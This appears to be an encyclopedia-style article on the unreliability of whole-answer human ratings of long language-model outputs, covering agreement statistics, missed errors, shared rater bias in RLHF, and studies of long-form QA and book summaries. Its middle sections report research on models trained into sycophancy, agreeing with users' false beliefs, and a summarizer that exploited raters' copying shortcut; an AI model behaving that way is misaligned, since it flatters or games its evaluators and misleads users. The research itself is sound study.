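# Unreliability of holistic human judgments of long model outputs

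## Whole-answer ratings and how their reliability is measured

A holistic judgment of a language model's output is a person's single score or choice for a whole text. Companies that build language models collect these judgments from raters (also called annotators, labelers, or evaluators) to compare and train models. The alternative is decomposed feedback, in which a rater separately judges parts of a text, such as its sentences or claims, or separate criteria, such as factuality and completeness.

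Whole-answer rating began with very short texts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 and showed raters story continuations of about a sentence and summaries of at most 75 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Developers now want the same kind of rating for research reports, summaries of books and working programs. A rater can check a sentence against its source fairly quickly, but twenty pages take much longer, and the rater still gives a single score in both cases.

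### One answer, two kinds of verdict

Suppose a user asks for a history of the Suez Canal and gets eight well-organized, readable paragraphs. One sentence gives the opening year as 1879, which is ten years too late. Another lists the British government as a founding shareholder, though it only bought its stake in 1875. The account also stops before 1956, when Egypt nationalized the canal.

A Likert rating is a score on a short fixed scale. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked raters to score overall quality from 1 to 7 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. If a rater gives the Suez answer a 5, someone who sees only the score can't tell why. The rater might have caught the wrong date and taken off two points, or caught nothing and found the prose a little flat.

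A pairwise preference is a rater's choice of the better of two outputs for the same request, sometimes with ties allowed. If a second answer reaches 1956 but is stiffer than the first and contains four false statements, the rater has to weigh coverage, accuracy and style against each other and then report only the winner. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a project on summaries of Reddit posts, OpenAI gave raters six qualities in rough order of importance but told them that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". Raters also scored accuracy separately, and any unsupported statement, however small, capped that score at 5 out of 7, but the overall score had no such cap.

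Comparisons have practical advantages over absolute scores. Ziegler and colleagues first tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that two good raters often used the scale differently, that scores could bunch at values like 7 and 8, and that raters shifted their standards as the model's outputs changed. But a comparison doesn't show how good either text is, so a choice between two bad answers looks the same as a choice between two good ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites evidence that preferences inferred from ratings differ significantly from those inferred from rankings.

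### From judgments to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses judgments of whole answers to train a language model. When Ouyang and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, about 40 contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. Raters then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same request, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer y a single number r(y) and predicts that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Training raises r for the answers raters preferred and lowers it for the ones they rejected. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce outputs with high r, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. The raters also ticked boxes for particular faults, including invented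 facts, but the reward model learned only from the rankings, which do not record which sentence was wrong. Other researchers have since trained models on judgments of parts of an answer.

### Disagreement, missed errors and shared bias

A holistic judgment can fail because raters disagree with each other, overlook errors, or share a bias that has little to do with quality. People often call all three "noise", but the remedy for random disagreement does not correct a shared bias.

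Disagreement between raters is the easiest form of unreliability to see. Raters in the InstructGPT project agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raters agreed 72 percent of the time, and the researchers who had designed the task agreed with each other only slightly more often, at 73 percent. The researchers' agreement ranged from about 65 percent on the hardest pairs to 80 percent on the easiest, and rose to about 95 percent when they had discussed the comparisons. I would be cautious about that last figure, because people also give way to one another in discussion, but it suggests that much of the disagreement came from points that one person had noticed and the other had not.

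Collecting more labels per pair helps reduce these errors. If raters err independently and each is right more often than not, their errors tend to cancel in a majority vote. On the summaries that enough raters had labeled, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. The project still collected only one label for most pairs so that it could cover more pairs.

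Missed errors may not show up as disagreement, because two raters who both overlook the erroneous "1879" still agree with each other. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care as tractable, though impossible to eliminate entirely. It classifies people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks as fundamental, meaning that fully solving the problem would require giving up human feedback in the form RLHF uses.

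With a shared bias, the arithmetic of averaging turns against the developer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the share of raters who prefer one answer as

p = p₀ + f × δ

where p₀ is the share without the bias, f is the fraction of judgments that the bias touches, and δ is how far it moves them. The number of labels appears nowhere in the formula. Let p₀ be 0.50, f be 0.20 and δ be 0.15: the observed share is then 0.53. With 100 labels the sampling error is about 5 percentage points and hides the shift. With 10,000 it is half a point, and the developer now knows very precisely that the answer is 53 percent, which is wrong.

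The reward model fits that 53 percent by giving the favored answer a lead of about 0.12 in r. At the theoretical optimum, optimization then multiplies the odds of the favored answer relative to the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used a penalty of 0.05 in its main runs, which would give a factor of about 11. Real training only approximates this optimum, so the factor illustrates how steep the formula is and is not a prediction for any particular model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus on raters under psychological strain, and they offer a hypothesis and illustrative values but no measurements. The same algebra would apply to bias from other sources, such as a common liking for long or confident answers.

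In an early example, Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarizer on 60,000 human labels, and it ended up copying whole sentences from its source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. By majority vote of three, raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96 percent of the Reddit comparisons and 84 percent of the news comparisons. The preference was partly fair, since raters had been told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences were mostly accurate. The researchers did not think this explained why the human summaries lost. They suspected that raters checked for copying because it is a fast way to confirm accuracy. If so, the majority votes only show that raters shared this shortcut.

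More recent evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user already believes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took factual questions to which the user had attached a wrong belief, generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the mistake rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the others. The experiments measured reward models' scores, so the link to human raters rests on a proof about an idealized reward model with unlimited data and on earlier findings that raters favor answers that match a user's views.

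Some disagreements between raters don't mean that anyone made a mistake. A student preparing for an exam on the 1956 crisis has good reason to choose the second Suez answer despite its errors, while a reader interested in the canal's construction has good reason to choose the first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates label noise from this kind of preference ambiguity, and gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too wordy. Averaging such votes produces a compromise that may suit neither user.

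Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that raters may interpret the same question differently. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, another actionable. Each may be consistent from one day to the next, so asking the same rater twice will not reveal the problem, but a clearer instruction would fix this. They also find that some raters are inconsistent. In tests on two datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Those prompts were value-laden questions, and they expect firmer preferences where one answer is clearly better than the other. Comparisons involving a long answer with buried errors fall somewhere between these cases, because one answer may well be better but the rater has to work out which.

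### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that people who guess also agree some of the time. Kappa, in the form that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator of kappa is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that two raters could achieve. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance alone, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

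Suppose two raters judge the same 200 pairs of answers. Both choose the first answer 95 times, both choose the second 55 times, and they disagree on the remaining 50. They agree on 75 percent of the pairs, and each picks the first answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random at those rates, both would have chosen the first answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the second with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.48.

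Correcting for chance matters most when comparing studies. In the 2019 paper, the authors agreed with each other on only 61 percent of Reddit summaries, well below 75 percent, but they were choosing the best of four, where random choice gives 25 percent agreement, so their kappa is also 0.48. Raters who agree on 72.6 percent of two-way choices have a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement is one half.

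One difficulty with kappa is that its value depends on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a statistical guide for medical researchers, gives several definitions, including one where every rater flips a fair coin and one where each rater's coin is weighted by that rater's own habits, as in the example above. With a fair coin, kappa in that example is 0.50. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* notes that Cohen's way of estimating chance has been criticized and that a rival has become more popular. Lopsided verdicts also lower kappa. If two raters each accept 90 of 100 answers and agree on 90 of the 100, chance agreement is already 0.82 and kappa is only 0.44, lower than for the raters who agreed on 75 percent. Many papers describe kappa values in words, and on the usual scale anything from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate".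 *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopedic study that uses the scale, describes its categories as arbitrary.

Neither measure shows whether the raters are right. To test that, a study needs a standard outside the ratings, such as planted errors, a known correct answer, or the judgment of an expert with much more time.

### How missed errors reverse a comparison

A small calculation illustrates how unreliable overlooked errors alone can make ratings. The first Suez answer has two false statements and the second has four. The calculation assumes that a reader notices each error independently with probability 0.5 and prefers the answer in which they noticed fewer.

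Of the two errors, the reader notices none, one or both with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Of the four, the reader notices none to all with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Multiplying out the fifteen combinations gives these results:

| What the reader counts | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer errors in the better answer | 42/64, about 66% |
| The same number in both | 15/64, about 23% |
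| Fewer errors in the worse answer | 7/64, about 11% |

So a careful reader with no bias and a sensible rule ranks the two answers correctly only two times in three, even though one has twice as many errors as the other. If the reader settles ties with a coin, that rises to 77 percent. Two such readers would agree about 65 percent of the time. Adding raters does help in this case, since a majority of three would be right about 87 percent of the time.

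If instead every reader sees the two errors in the better answer, but notices each of the four in the worse answer with probability only 0.2, a reader counts fewer errors in the worse answer 82 percent of the time. With ties broken by coin flip, the reader picks the worse answer 90 percent of the time, and a majority of three readers picks it 97 percent of the time. Agreement between two readers rises from 65 to 81 percent, so anyone who judged the data by agreement alone would conclude that its quality had improved.

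The model leaves out a good deal. It counts all errors equally, though a wrong date may matter less than a wrong account of who owned the canal. Readers tire, so they are probably less likely to catch an error in the eighth paragraph than in the first. Detections are not really independent either, since someone who knows the canal's history will tend to catch several errors and someone who doesn't may catch none. Readers also flag true statements as false. The count also excludes omissions, and a reader could not tell from the text alone that the first answer should have gone on to 1956.

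## Paragraph-length answers judged by crowd workers and by experts

Long-form question answering means answering a question with a paragraph or more instead of a short fact. Researchers often test it on questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations of things like how inflation works or why boats are white. Most of the answers are one or two hundred words long, far shorter than a research report, but raters still find them hard to judge.

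In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) asked 20 volunteers, mostly graduate students in computer science, to compare pairs of answers. Some answers came from the researchers' own system, which topped the public leaderboard for these questions in April 2021. The system retrieved passages from Wikipedia, then wrote an answer of about 190 words using a model with 486 million parameters, which is very small by later standards. The volunteers could declare a tie and look things up, preferably on Wikipedia. They reported spending about two minutes on each pair.

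In one test the researchers gave the model random passages in place of the relevant ones. With one setting of the model, raters preferred the answer based on relevant passages 78 times and the one based on random passages 64 times, and called 51 ties. With another setting the counts were 52, 63 and 54. The counts were probably close because the two kinds of answer were about equally good, not because raters couldn't tell good answers from bad. Both kinds shared nearly the same amount of wording with the relevant passages, although the model had seen those passages in only one case, so it apparently wasn't using what it retrieved. Raters were much more decisive when the system's answer competed with the longest human-written answer to the same question. They preferred the human answer 68 percent of the time with the first setting and 72 percent with the second, and called fewer ties, so two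 minutes was enough for them to see a large difference.

In interviews that Krishna and colleagues held afterwards, the volunteers said they often didn't know the subject, which made it hard to assess whether an answer was correct, and they thought experts would do better. They also found the length of the answers taxing, especially when one part was right and the rest repeated or contradicted it. For example, the system's explanation of why boats are white begins with sensible points about cost and ease of cleaning, but continues with the claim that many boats have "an airbreathing function" that helps them stay afloat.

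### Checking answers against supplied evidence

OpenAI's WebGPT project, which Nakano and colleagues published in 2021, gave raters evidence to make up for what they didn't know. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and wrote answers from the pages it found. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports that crowd workers could consult passages from those pages while they compared two answers. They followed detailed steps, then gave an overall verdict on how useful each answer would be to the person who asked. The project collected 17,598 comparisons between model answers, about a quarter of them ties. Most pairs had only one rater, but on a subset where the project could measure agreement, raters agreed 73 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate in the InstructGPT project.

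Supplying evidence changes what a rater checks. WebGPT's raters assessed whether the passages supported an answer, not whether it was true. An answer that faithfully follows a mistaken or outdated passage can be false, and a rater without outside knowledge would have no reason to object.

The data that Xu and colleagues compiled weakly suggest that this check did little to separate the answers. When WebGPT's raters compared model answers with human-written ones, they scored factuality in 590 cases and called 441 of them (75 percent) ties. On overall usefulness, they called only 16 percent ties. Perhaps the sources supported both answers that often. But the raters still chose an overall winner in most cases, so something other than factuality must usually have decided their choice.

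### Thirteen experts and 260 judgments

Xu and colleagues recruited experts through the freelancing site Upwork, requiring at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields: biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history. Thirty-five candidates took a paid trial of five pairs each, and 13 met the standard and agreed to continue. Biology and history had three experts each, physics and economics had two each, and the other fields had one each.

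The experts compared one pair of answers for each of 140 questions, 20 per field. In 75 pairs, one answer came from text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model from 2022, and the other was a popular Reddit reply. The other 65 pairs consisted of a popular Reddit reply and one with fewer upvotes. The researchers used questions posted after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the replies.

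The experts made 260 judgments, each time choosing the better of two answers, noting whether the choice was hard, and writing a paragraph explaining their choice. They reported taking 15 to 30 minutes per question, roughly ten times as long as Krishna's volunteers. Part of that time was spent writing the explanations, which averaged 174 words, nearly as many as the two answers together. The experts were paid $3.25 per question, or $6.50 to $13 an hour, so they had some reason to hurry.

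Averaged over the fields, the experts preferred GPT-3's answer to the human one 62 percent of the time. The figure was 90 percent in economics and law but only 24 percent in history, where the questions were the longest and most complex and the human answers averaged 356 words.

Kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. The other three fields had only one expert each, so kappa could not be calculated. The samples are too small to rank the fields. If chance agreement is one half, two experts who agree on 14 of 20 questions have a kappa of 0.40 and two who agree on 15 have a kappa of 0.50, so a single question may account for the gap between economics and physics.

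Across the fields with several experts, two experts agreed about 80 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for WebGPT's crowd workers. Expertise and time probably account for some of the seven-point gap, but the answers being compared also differed. WebGPT's crowd workers mostly compared two answers from versions of the same system. Many of the experts' comparisons were between two Reddit replies, and the experts agreed more often on those than on comparisons that included a model answer.

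### The reasons that experts and crowd workers gave

To find out what drove the choices, Xu and colleagues sampled 50 justifications written by their experts and 50 by WebGPT's crowd workers, each comparing a model answer with a human one. They recorded which of nine qualities each justification mentioned and which seemed to decide the choice.

Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Completeness, meaning whether the answer covers everything the question needs, was the deciding factor 12 times for experts and 6 times for crowd workers. Crowd workers gave more weight to conciseness and specific detail, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject. The two groups cited ease of understanding equally often, and it was the most common deciding factor for both.

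Asked whether the body absorbs all blood clots, a Reddit user with a clotting disorder replied that blood thinners make clots dissolve faster. One expert rejected this because blood thinners cannot break down clots. Without that knowledge, a lay reader would have little reason to doubt the reply, which is fluent and comes from someone with personal experience.

The comparison has weaknesses, however. The two groups judged different questions and models. The experts' form also included explicit questions about whether each answer contained factual errors, covered every aspect of the question and was easy to follow. It had no questions about conciseness or specific detail, which experts mentioned less. WebGPT's justifications were optional and averaged 46 words, which left less room to mention any quality. In samples of 50, a gap of 12 to 6 could easily be due to chance. The difference on factuality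 is large enough to take seriously, but the form may have produced part of it.

Xu and colleagues also trained two models on thousands of WebGPT's whole-answer comparisons to predict which answer a person would choose. The models were right about 60 percent of the time on new pairs of WebGPT answers. On the experts' pairs they were right 67 and 69 percent of the time, about as often as always picking the longer answer, which was right 68 percent of the time. Both models were small, and a larger one might have learned more.

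### Differing priorities and missed errors

Xu and colleagues maintain that when two experts disagree, both have evaluated the answers properly. They argue that because people weigh the many qualities of a long answer differently, asking for a single overall verdict is a poor way to evaluate it.

Agreement rates can't show whether experts disagree because their tastes differ or, as the simplest opposing view holds, because one answer in each pair really is better and every disagreement is a mistake. If that view is right and each expert independently picks the better answer with probability q, two experts agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 80 percent then implies that an expert is right about 89 percent of the time, and the crowd workers' 73 percent implies about 84 percent. But the experts could also agree 80 percent of the time if none of them ever erred and their tastes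 simply differed. The evidence for either explanation therefore has to come from what the experts wrote.

Two physicists compared explanations of how a loudspeaker produces several frequencies at once. One answer likened sound to ocean waves that collide and combine. The first physicist marked it down because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves longitudinal. The second chose it because the analogy made the idea easy to grasp. Xu and colleagues present this as a clash between factuality and ease of understanding. They may be right, but the second physicist's comment doesn't mention the objection, so that physicist may have overlooked it. The first may also have been too strict, because both kinds of wave add together in the way the answer describes.

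The reason for disagreement is clearer in an economics example, where two experts compared answers to a question about what toll roads are for. One rejected an answer because it gave only one use of tolls and included irrelevant material, while the other preferred it. Both could check how many uses the answer gave, but how much the omission matters depends on each expert's priorities.

Experts can also agree on an answer that contains an error. Two biologists compared explanations of how sperm come to carry an X or a Y chromosome. Both chose the longer one; the first praised its example, and the second its detail and flow. As the paper prints it, that answer states that a male has an XY pair "and a female has an XY pair", but females have two X chromosomes. The Reddit user who wrote it probably made a typo. The paper abridges the experts' comments, but the parts it prints don't mention the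 mistake.

Something similar may have happened with a question about why people go bald on top. An expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it gave both a hormonal cause and an environmental one, which was that hair on the sides gets less sun. The same expert then wrote that genes explain 95 percent of cases, which leaves little room for sunlight. The expert seems to have judged the answer more complete because it included a doubtful claim.

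Differing priorities explain part of the disagreement, but the data don't support the claim that no expert failed. One test would be to show each expert the other's objections and ask for a second verdict. An expert who accepts the correction about waves but still prefers the analogy has different priorities, whereas changing sides would show that the expert had missed something. OpenAI's researchers agreed much more on the Reddit summaries they had discussed, which suggests that missed points can account for a large share of the disagreement.

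### Marking errors inside the answers

Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) asked experts to choose between answers and also to mark the faults in each one. Their dataset, HaluQuestQA, covers 698 Reddit questions in the same seven fields, with three experts per field. For each question, the experts compared the most upvoted human reply with an answer from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which was told to write about the same number of words. They highlighted passages and explained what was wrong with them, marking about 1,800 errors of five types: false assumptions in the question, factual errors, irrelevant material, missing information, and unhelpful examples or links.

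Experts preferred GPT-4's answer 81 percent of the time, but their marks show that its answers still had flaws. Both GPT-4 and the Reddit users scored well on factuality and relevance but left out information the experts thought a reader needed and gave poor references. GPT-4 invented web links, while the human writers tended to digress into unhelpful examples. A developer who saw only the preferences would not learn about the missing information or the fake links.

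Experts also marked false assumptions in about 40 percent of the questions on technology and economics. Comparing two answers cannot show whether the question itself made sense, because one answer is still preferred even if both accept a false assumption.

Marking errors is also ambiguous. About 40 percent of the marks covered exactly one sentence, 35 percent covered a phrase, and 25 percent covered several sentences, so a fixed unit would fit many errors badly. The categories overlap too. In an answer about diet soda, an expert objected that a claim about artificial ingredients was untrue but labeled the objection as missing information. Experts' views of what an answer should have included are partly a matter of taste, particularly on a forum that promises simple explanations.

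Sachdeva and colleagues measured how well experts agreed on which answer was better for about 15 percent of the questions. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does.

| Field | GPT-3 and Reddit answers (kappa) | GPT-4 and Reddit answers (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Physics | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Economics | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| History | 0.65 | 0.52 |
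| Chemistry | one expert | 0.20 |
| Technology | one expert | 0.53 |
| Law | one expert | 0.59 |

In all four comparable fields, experts agreed less about the GPT-4 pairs than Xu's experts did about theirs. Better answers may be harder to rank, but the two studies also used different experts and instructions, and the GPT-4 agreement figures come from 15 percent of the questions, only about 15 per field. The alpha of 0.01 in physics means that agreement was no better than chance. If the experts chose GPT-4 as often in this subset as in the rest of the data, two physicists agreed on about 56 percent of pairs and two historians on about 92 percent. Alpha in physics was 0.50 in Xu's study, so neither result is strong evidence about physics as a subject.

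Like Xu's team, Sachdeva and colleagues deny that the disagreement is a failure of their evaluation and attribute it to the difficulty of identifying errors in detail. In doing so they concede that experts can miss errors, which is a significant limitation. The agreement figures measure only overall preference, so they don't show whether two experts would have marked the same passages.

A later experiment in the same project came closer to directly comparing judgments of completeness with judgments of overall quality. The researchers trained a model to point out sentences with missing information and had a second model rewrite answers accordingly. Three raters then compared the original and rewritten answers to 150 questions from three datasets. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on which answer covered the question more fully, but only 0.31 on which was better overall.

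The contrast is striking because the same people read the same pairs, but the lack of a tie option seems to explain part of it. In one of the three datasets, which consists of ambiguous factual questions, raters called 82 percent of the pairs equally complete. The overall question seems to have offered no tie, so they had to pick a winner between near equals, and agreement on that question fell to 0.02. Completeness was also easy to judge because the rewriting aimed to add missing information. Still, even in the dataset with the highest overall agreement, raters reached only 0.61 on which answer was better, compared with 0.92 on which was more complete.

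### Doctors with six separate questions

In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024) had doctors compare pairs of answers on six separate criteria. The researchers drew batches of 100 questions from a pool of 1,077 that members of the public had typed into a medical assistant. Models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote the answers. Two of three doctors judged each batch. For each pair, they decided which answer was more correct, more helpful, more likely to cause harm, better reasoned, more efficient, and more biased toward a demographic group. They could also rate the two answers equally good or equally bad.

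The form defines correctness by the current consensus of scientists and clinicians, which gives the doctors a common standard. However, the doctors specialized in radiology and pathology, and the public asks about many other areas of medicine, so they probably judged many answers as well-trained generalists.

The doctors helped simplify the form. They found five levels of question difficulty too hard to tell apart, so the researchers cut them to three. They also suggested merging "missing important content" and "unnecessary additional content" into one criterion, efficiency. Like an overall verdict, but on a smaller scale, this criterion combines separate judgments into one. If one answer leaves out a dangerous drug interaction and the other pads its advice with background, a doctor has to weigh the omission against the padding and record only a winner.

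GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled in the same form, and there is some sign that efficiency was hard for them to judge. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 811 of the models' 4,800 verdicts, most often on efficiency and correctness and least often on bias. The two models agreed with each other on 71 percent of verdicts (kappa 0.55), but this doesn't show how often the doctors agreed with each other.

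### A million preferences from older votes

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, February 2026) contains 1.3 million pairwise preferences on about 300,000 long-form questions. With that many comparisons, random disagreement between raters should matter much less. But the researchers pooled existing labels instead of collecting new ones. All three of their sources date from 2023 or earlier, so the dataset provides little evidence about how people judge the models of 2026.

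One source is a set of about 17,000 comparisons that Xu and colleagues had compiled, largely from WebGPT. Another is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots. The third and by far the largest is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, in which preferences are inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. A comment counts as preferred over another if it appeared later but has a higher score. This rule has some justification, since the earlier comment had more time to collect votes. Judging by the sizes of the sources, at least 95 percent of the 1.3 million preferences must come from such votes.

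A vote is a weaker judgment than a comparison, because the people who voted for one comment may never have read the other, and nobody knows how long they spent or what they checked. In 65 pairs from Xu's study, experts compared a popular Reddit reply with a less popular one. They agreed with the votes 62 percent of the time, ranging from 40 percent in technology to 80 percent in history. This is only a rough test, since the pairs were few and did not follow the same rule about timing. Still, if votes agree with expert judgment that loosely, a million of them will measure popularity much more precisely than quality.

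Jahan and colleagues report how well five students agreed on whether a prompt counted as a long-form question. Their agreement on Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.65 for the first hundred prompts and 0.55 for a second, harder hundred. A language model then applied the same definition to the full collection. The agreement figures describe how the researchers selected questions, not how reliably anyone chose between answers.

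The dataset is more informative about which qualities people prefer in an answer. On a sample of about 5,000 pairs, Jahan and colleagues scored each answer on nine qualities with automatic tools and fitted a simple statistical model that predicts the preferred answer from the differences in score. Coherence had the largest weight at 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41. Factuality had a weight of only 0.05. This fits the worry that people reward what they can see on the page, but the automatic factuality scores may be inaccurate, or the paired answers may rarely have differed in accuracy. Relevance had a weight of −0.31, which more likely reflects overlap between the scores than a preference for less relevant answers.

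The statistical model picked the preferred answer 68 percent of the time, and GPT-4o 69 percent. Giving GPT-4o definitions of the nine qualities raised its score by less than half a percentage point. WebGPT's raters agreed on only 73 percent of comparisons, so an automatic judge that scores around 70 percent on labels like these may have little room to improve. Such a judge would also lose points for catching errors that the original voters missed.

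## Summaries of whole books

To check a summary of a book, a rater has to know the book, and books take a long time to read. For an OpenAI project described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) paid people to read recent books, and each book took them over 12 hours on average. A rater who hasn't read the book can still notice clumsy prose or a plot that contradicts itself, but can't judge faithfulness, which is whether the book supports everything in the summary.

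One model-written summary in the project, of Suzanne Redfearn's novel *In an Instant*, describes a character called Vance searching for "his brother Oz" for five days. In the novel, Oz is the brother of the main character, Finn, and Vance is her sister's boyfriend. The sentence is clear and plausible, so only someone who knows the novel would notice the error. Raters who had read the novel gave the summary 1.5 out of 7 for accuracy.

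Researchers have tried to avoid paying raters to read whole books by having them judge short passages, by asking only whether the summary makes sense, and by finding raters who had already read the book.

### Splitting the book and judging each step

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. These models could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so they couldn't process a whole book at once. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarized each group. They usually repeated this step for two more rounds, until one summary of the whole book was left. At each step, the model's input also included summaries of the preceding parts of the book.

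People gave feedback on individual steps by writing sample summaries and comparing pairs of model-written ones, and the researchers trained the model on this feedback with RLHF. Raters needed about 2.5 minutes to read a single passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. Wu and colleagues estimate that feedback on whole books would have taken over 50 times as long per judgment.

To save this time, raters judged each summary only against the text that the model had received at that step. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other model-written summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A rater who sees the same passage might accept this. A rater one level up, who sees only the summary,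 would have to treat the proposal as fact and mark down a summary that correctly mentioned a dance.

Wu and colleagues wanted raters to be able to consult the original text when they needed it, but decided against this because their models could handle so little text and because it would have complicated the software and the raters' task. They found that raters agreed less when the summaries they were working from were less coherent, so feedback on the higher steps was probably noisier.

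Splitting a book can also hide details that matter only in aggregate. If a novelist builds up resentment between two characters through small details in many chapters, each detail may be too minor for a passage summary, and raters at the higher steps won't know that anything is missing. Every step could then earn a good rating even though the final summary lacks the book's main theme. The ratings are consistent with this, since full-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any individual step. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that accumulate from one step to the next.

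### Ratings from people who had read the book

To measure the quality of the finished summaries, Wu and colleagues had raters read the full books. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the review site Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the models' training data, and assigned two raters to each. Each rater read the book, wrote a summary, and then rated the models' summaries and the other rater's summary from 1 to 7. At 12 hours per book, the reading alone took about 1,000 hours.

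Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15 percent received a 5, scores that raters also gave to some human-written summaries. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than the human ones. The most frequent complaint was that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong person. It also tended to miss a book's main point. For example, one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Most people could notice that omission without reading the memoir, but few raters know a new novel's plot well enough to notice a similar one.

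The raters agreed on which of two model-written summaries was better nearly 80 percent of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of almost 0.6 if chance agreement is one half. The experts in Xu's study agreed about as often on answers of a few hundred words. A long source therefore doesn't by itself make overall ratings inconsistent if the raters have read it.

Some of this agreement probably came from easy comparisons, because the summaries came from models of two sizes, trained in three ways, and the worst were very bad. One summary of Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom* describes a quarrel about a funeral twice in identical sentences. It scored 1.5 overall, while a summary by a better model scored 3, and two readers would rarely disagree about which of those was better. The raters may also have agreed more because they wrote their own summaries first, which made them decide what mattered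 in the book.

### Marking confusion in the summary alone

In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had raters judge only whether summaries were coherent, meaning logical and easy to follow, without access to the books. They bought 100 books published within the previous year and had GPT-4 summarize each one in two ways. In hierarchical merging, which resembles Wu's method, the model summarizes chunks of the book and then merges the summaries. In incremental updating, the model goes through the book in order and revises a running summary after each chunk.

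Four freelance proofreaders each read the summaries of 25 books. They highlighted every confusing passage and wrote a question about it, such as "Who is this mysterious man?" Annotating each summary took about half an hour and cost $15. The proofreaders marked 840 errors in the summaries produced by incremental updating (8.4 per summary) and 353 in those produced by merging (3.5 per summary). Part of this gap apparently reflects length. Chang and colleagues sorted the errors into eight types, and their rates for these types add up to about 22 errors per 100 sentences for incremental updating and 13 for merging, a smaller relative difference than in the raw counts. With both methods, the most common error was mentioning a person or thing without enough explanation.

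This method can't detect false statements about a book, because the raters see only the summary. In a summary of the novel *A History of Burning*, Claude 2 named the wrong woman as the mother of a character called Hari. GPT-4 named the right mother in one place and the wrong one in another. A rater could notice that GPT-4's summary contradicts itself but couldn't tell which mother is correct, and would probably miss Claude 2's mistake. Even a summary of an invented plot could get a perfect score if the plot made sense. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they didn't assess faithfulness because the books were so long.

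Raters may also mark faithful sentences as errors. If the author keeps the mysterious man's identity secret, a good summary might do the same.

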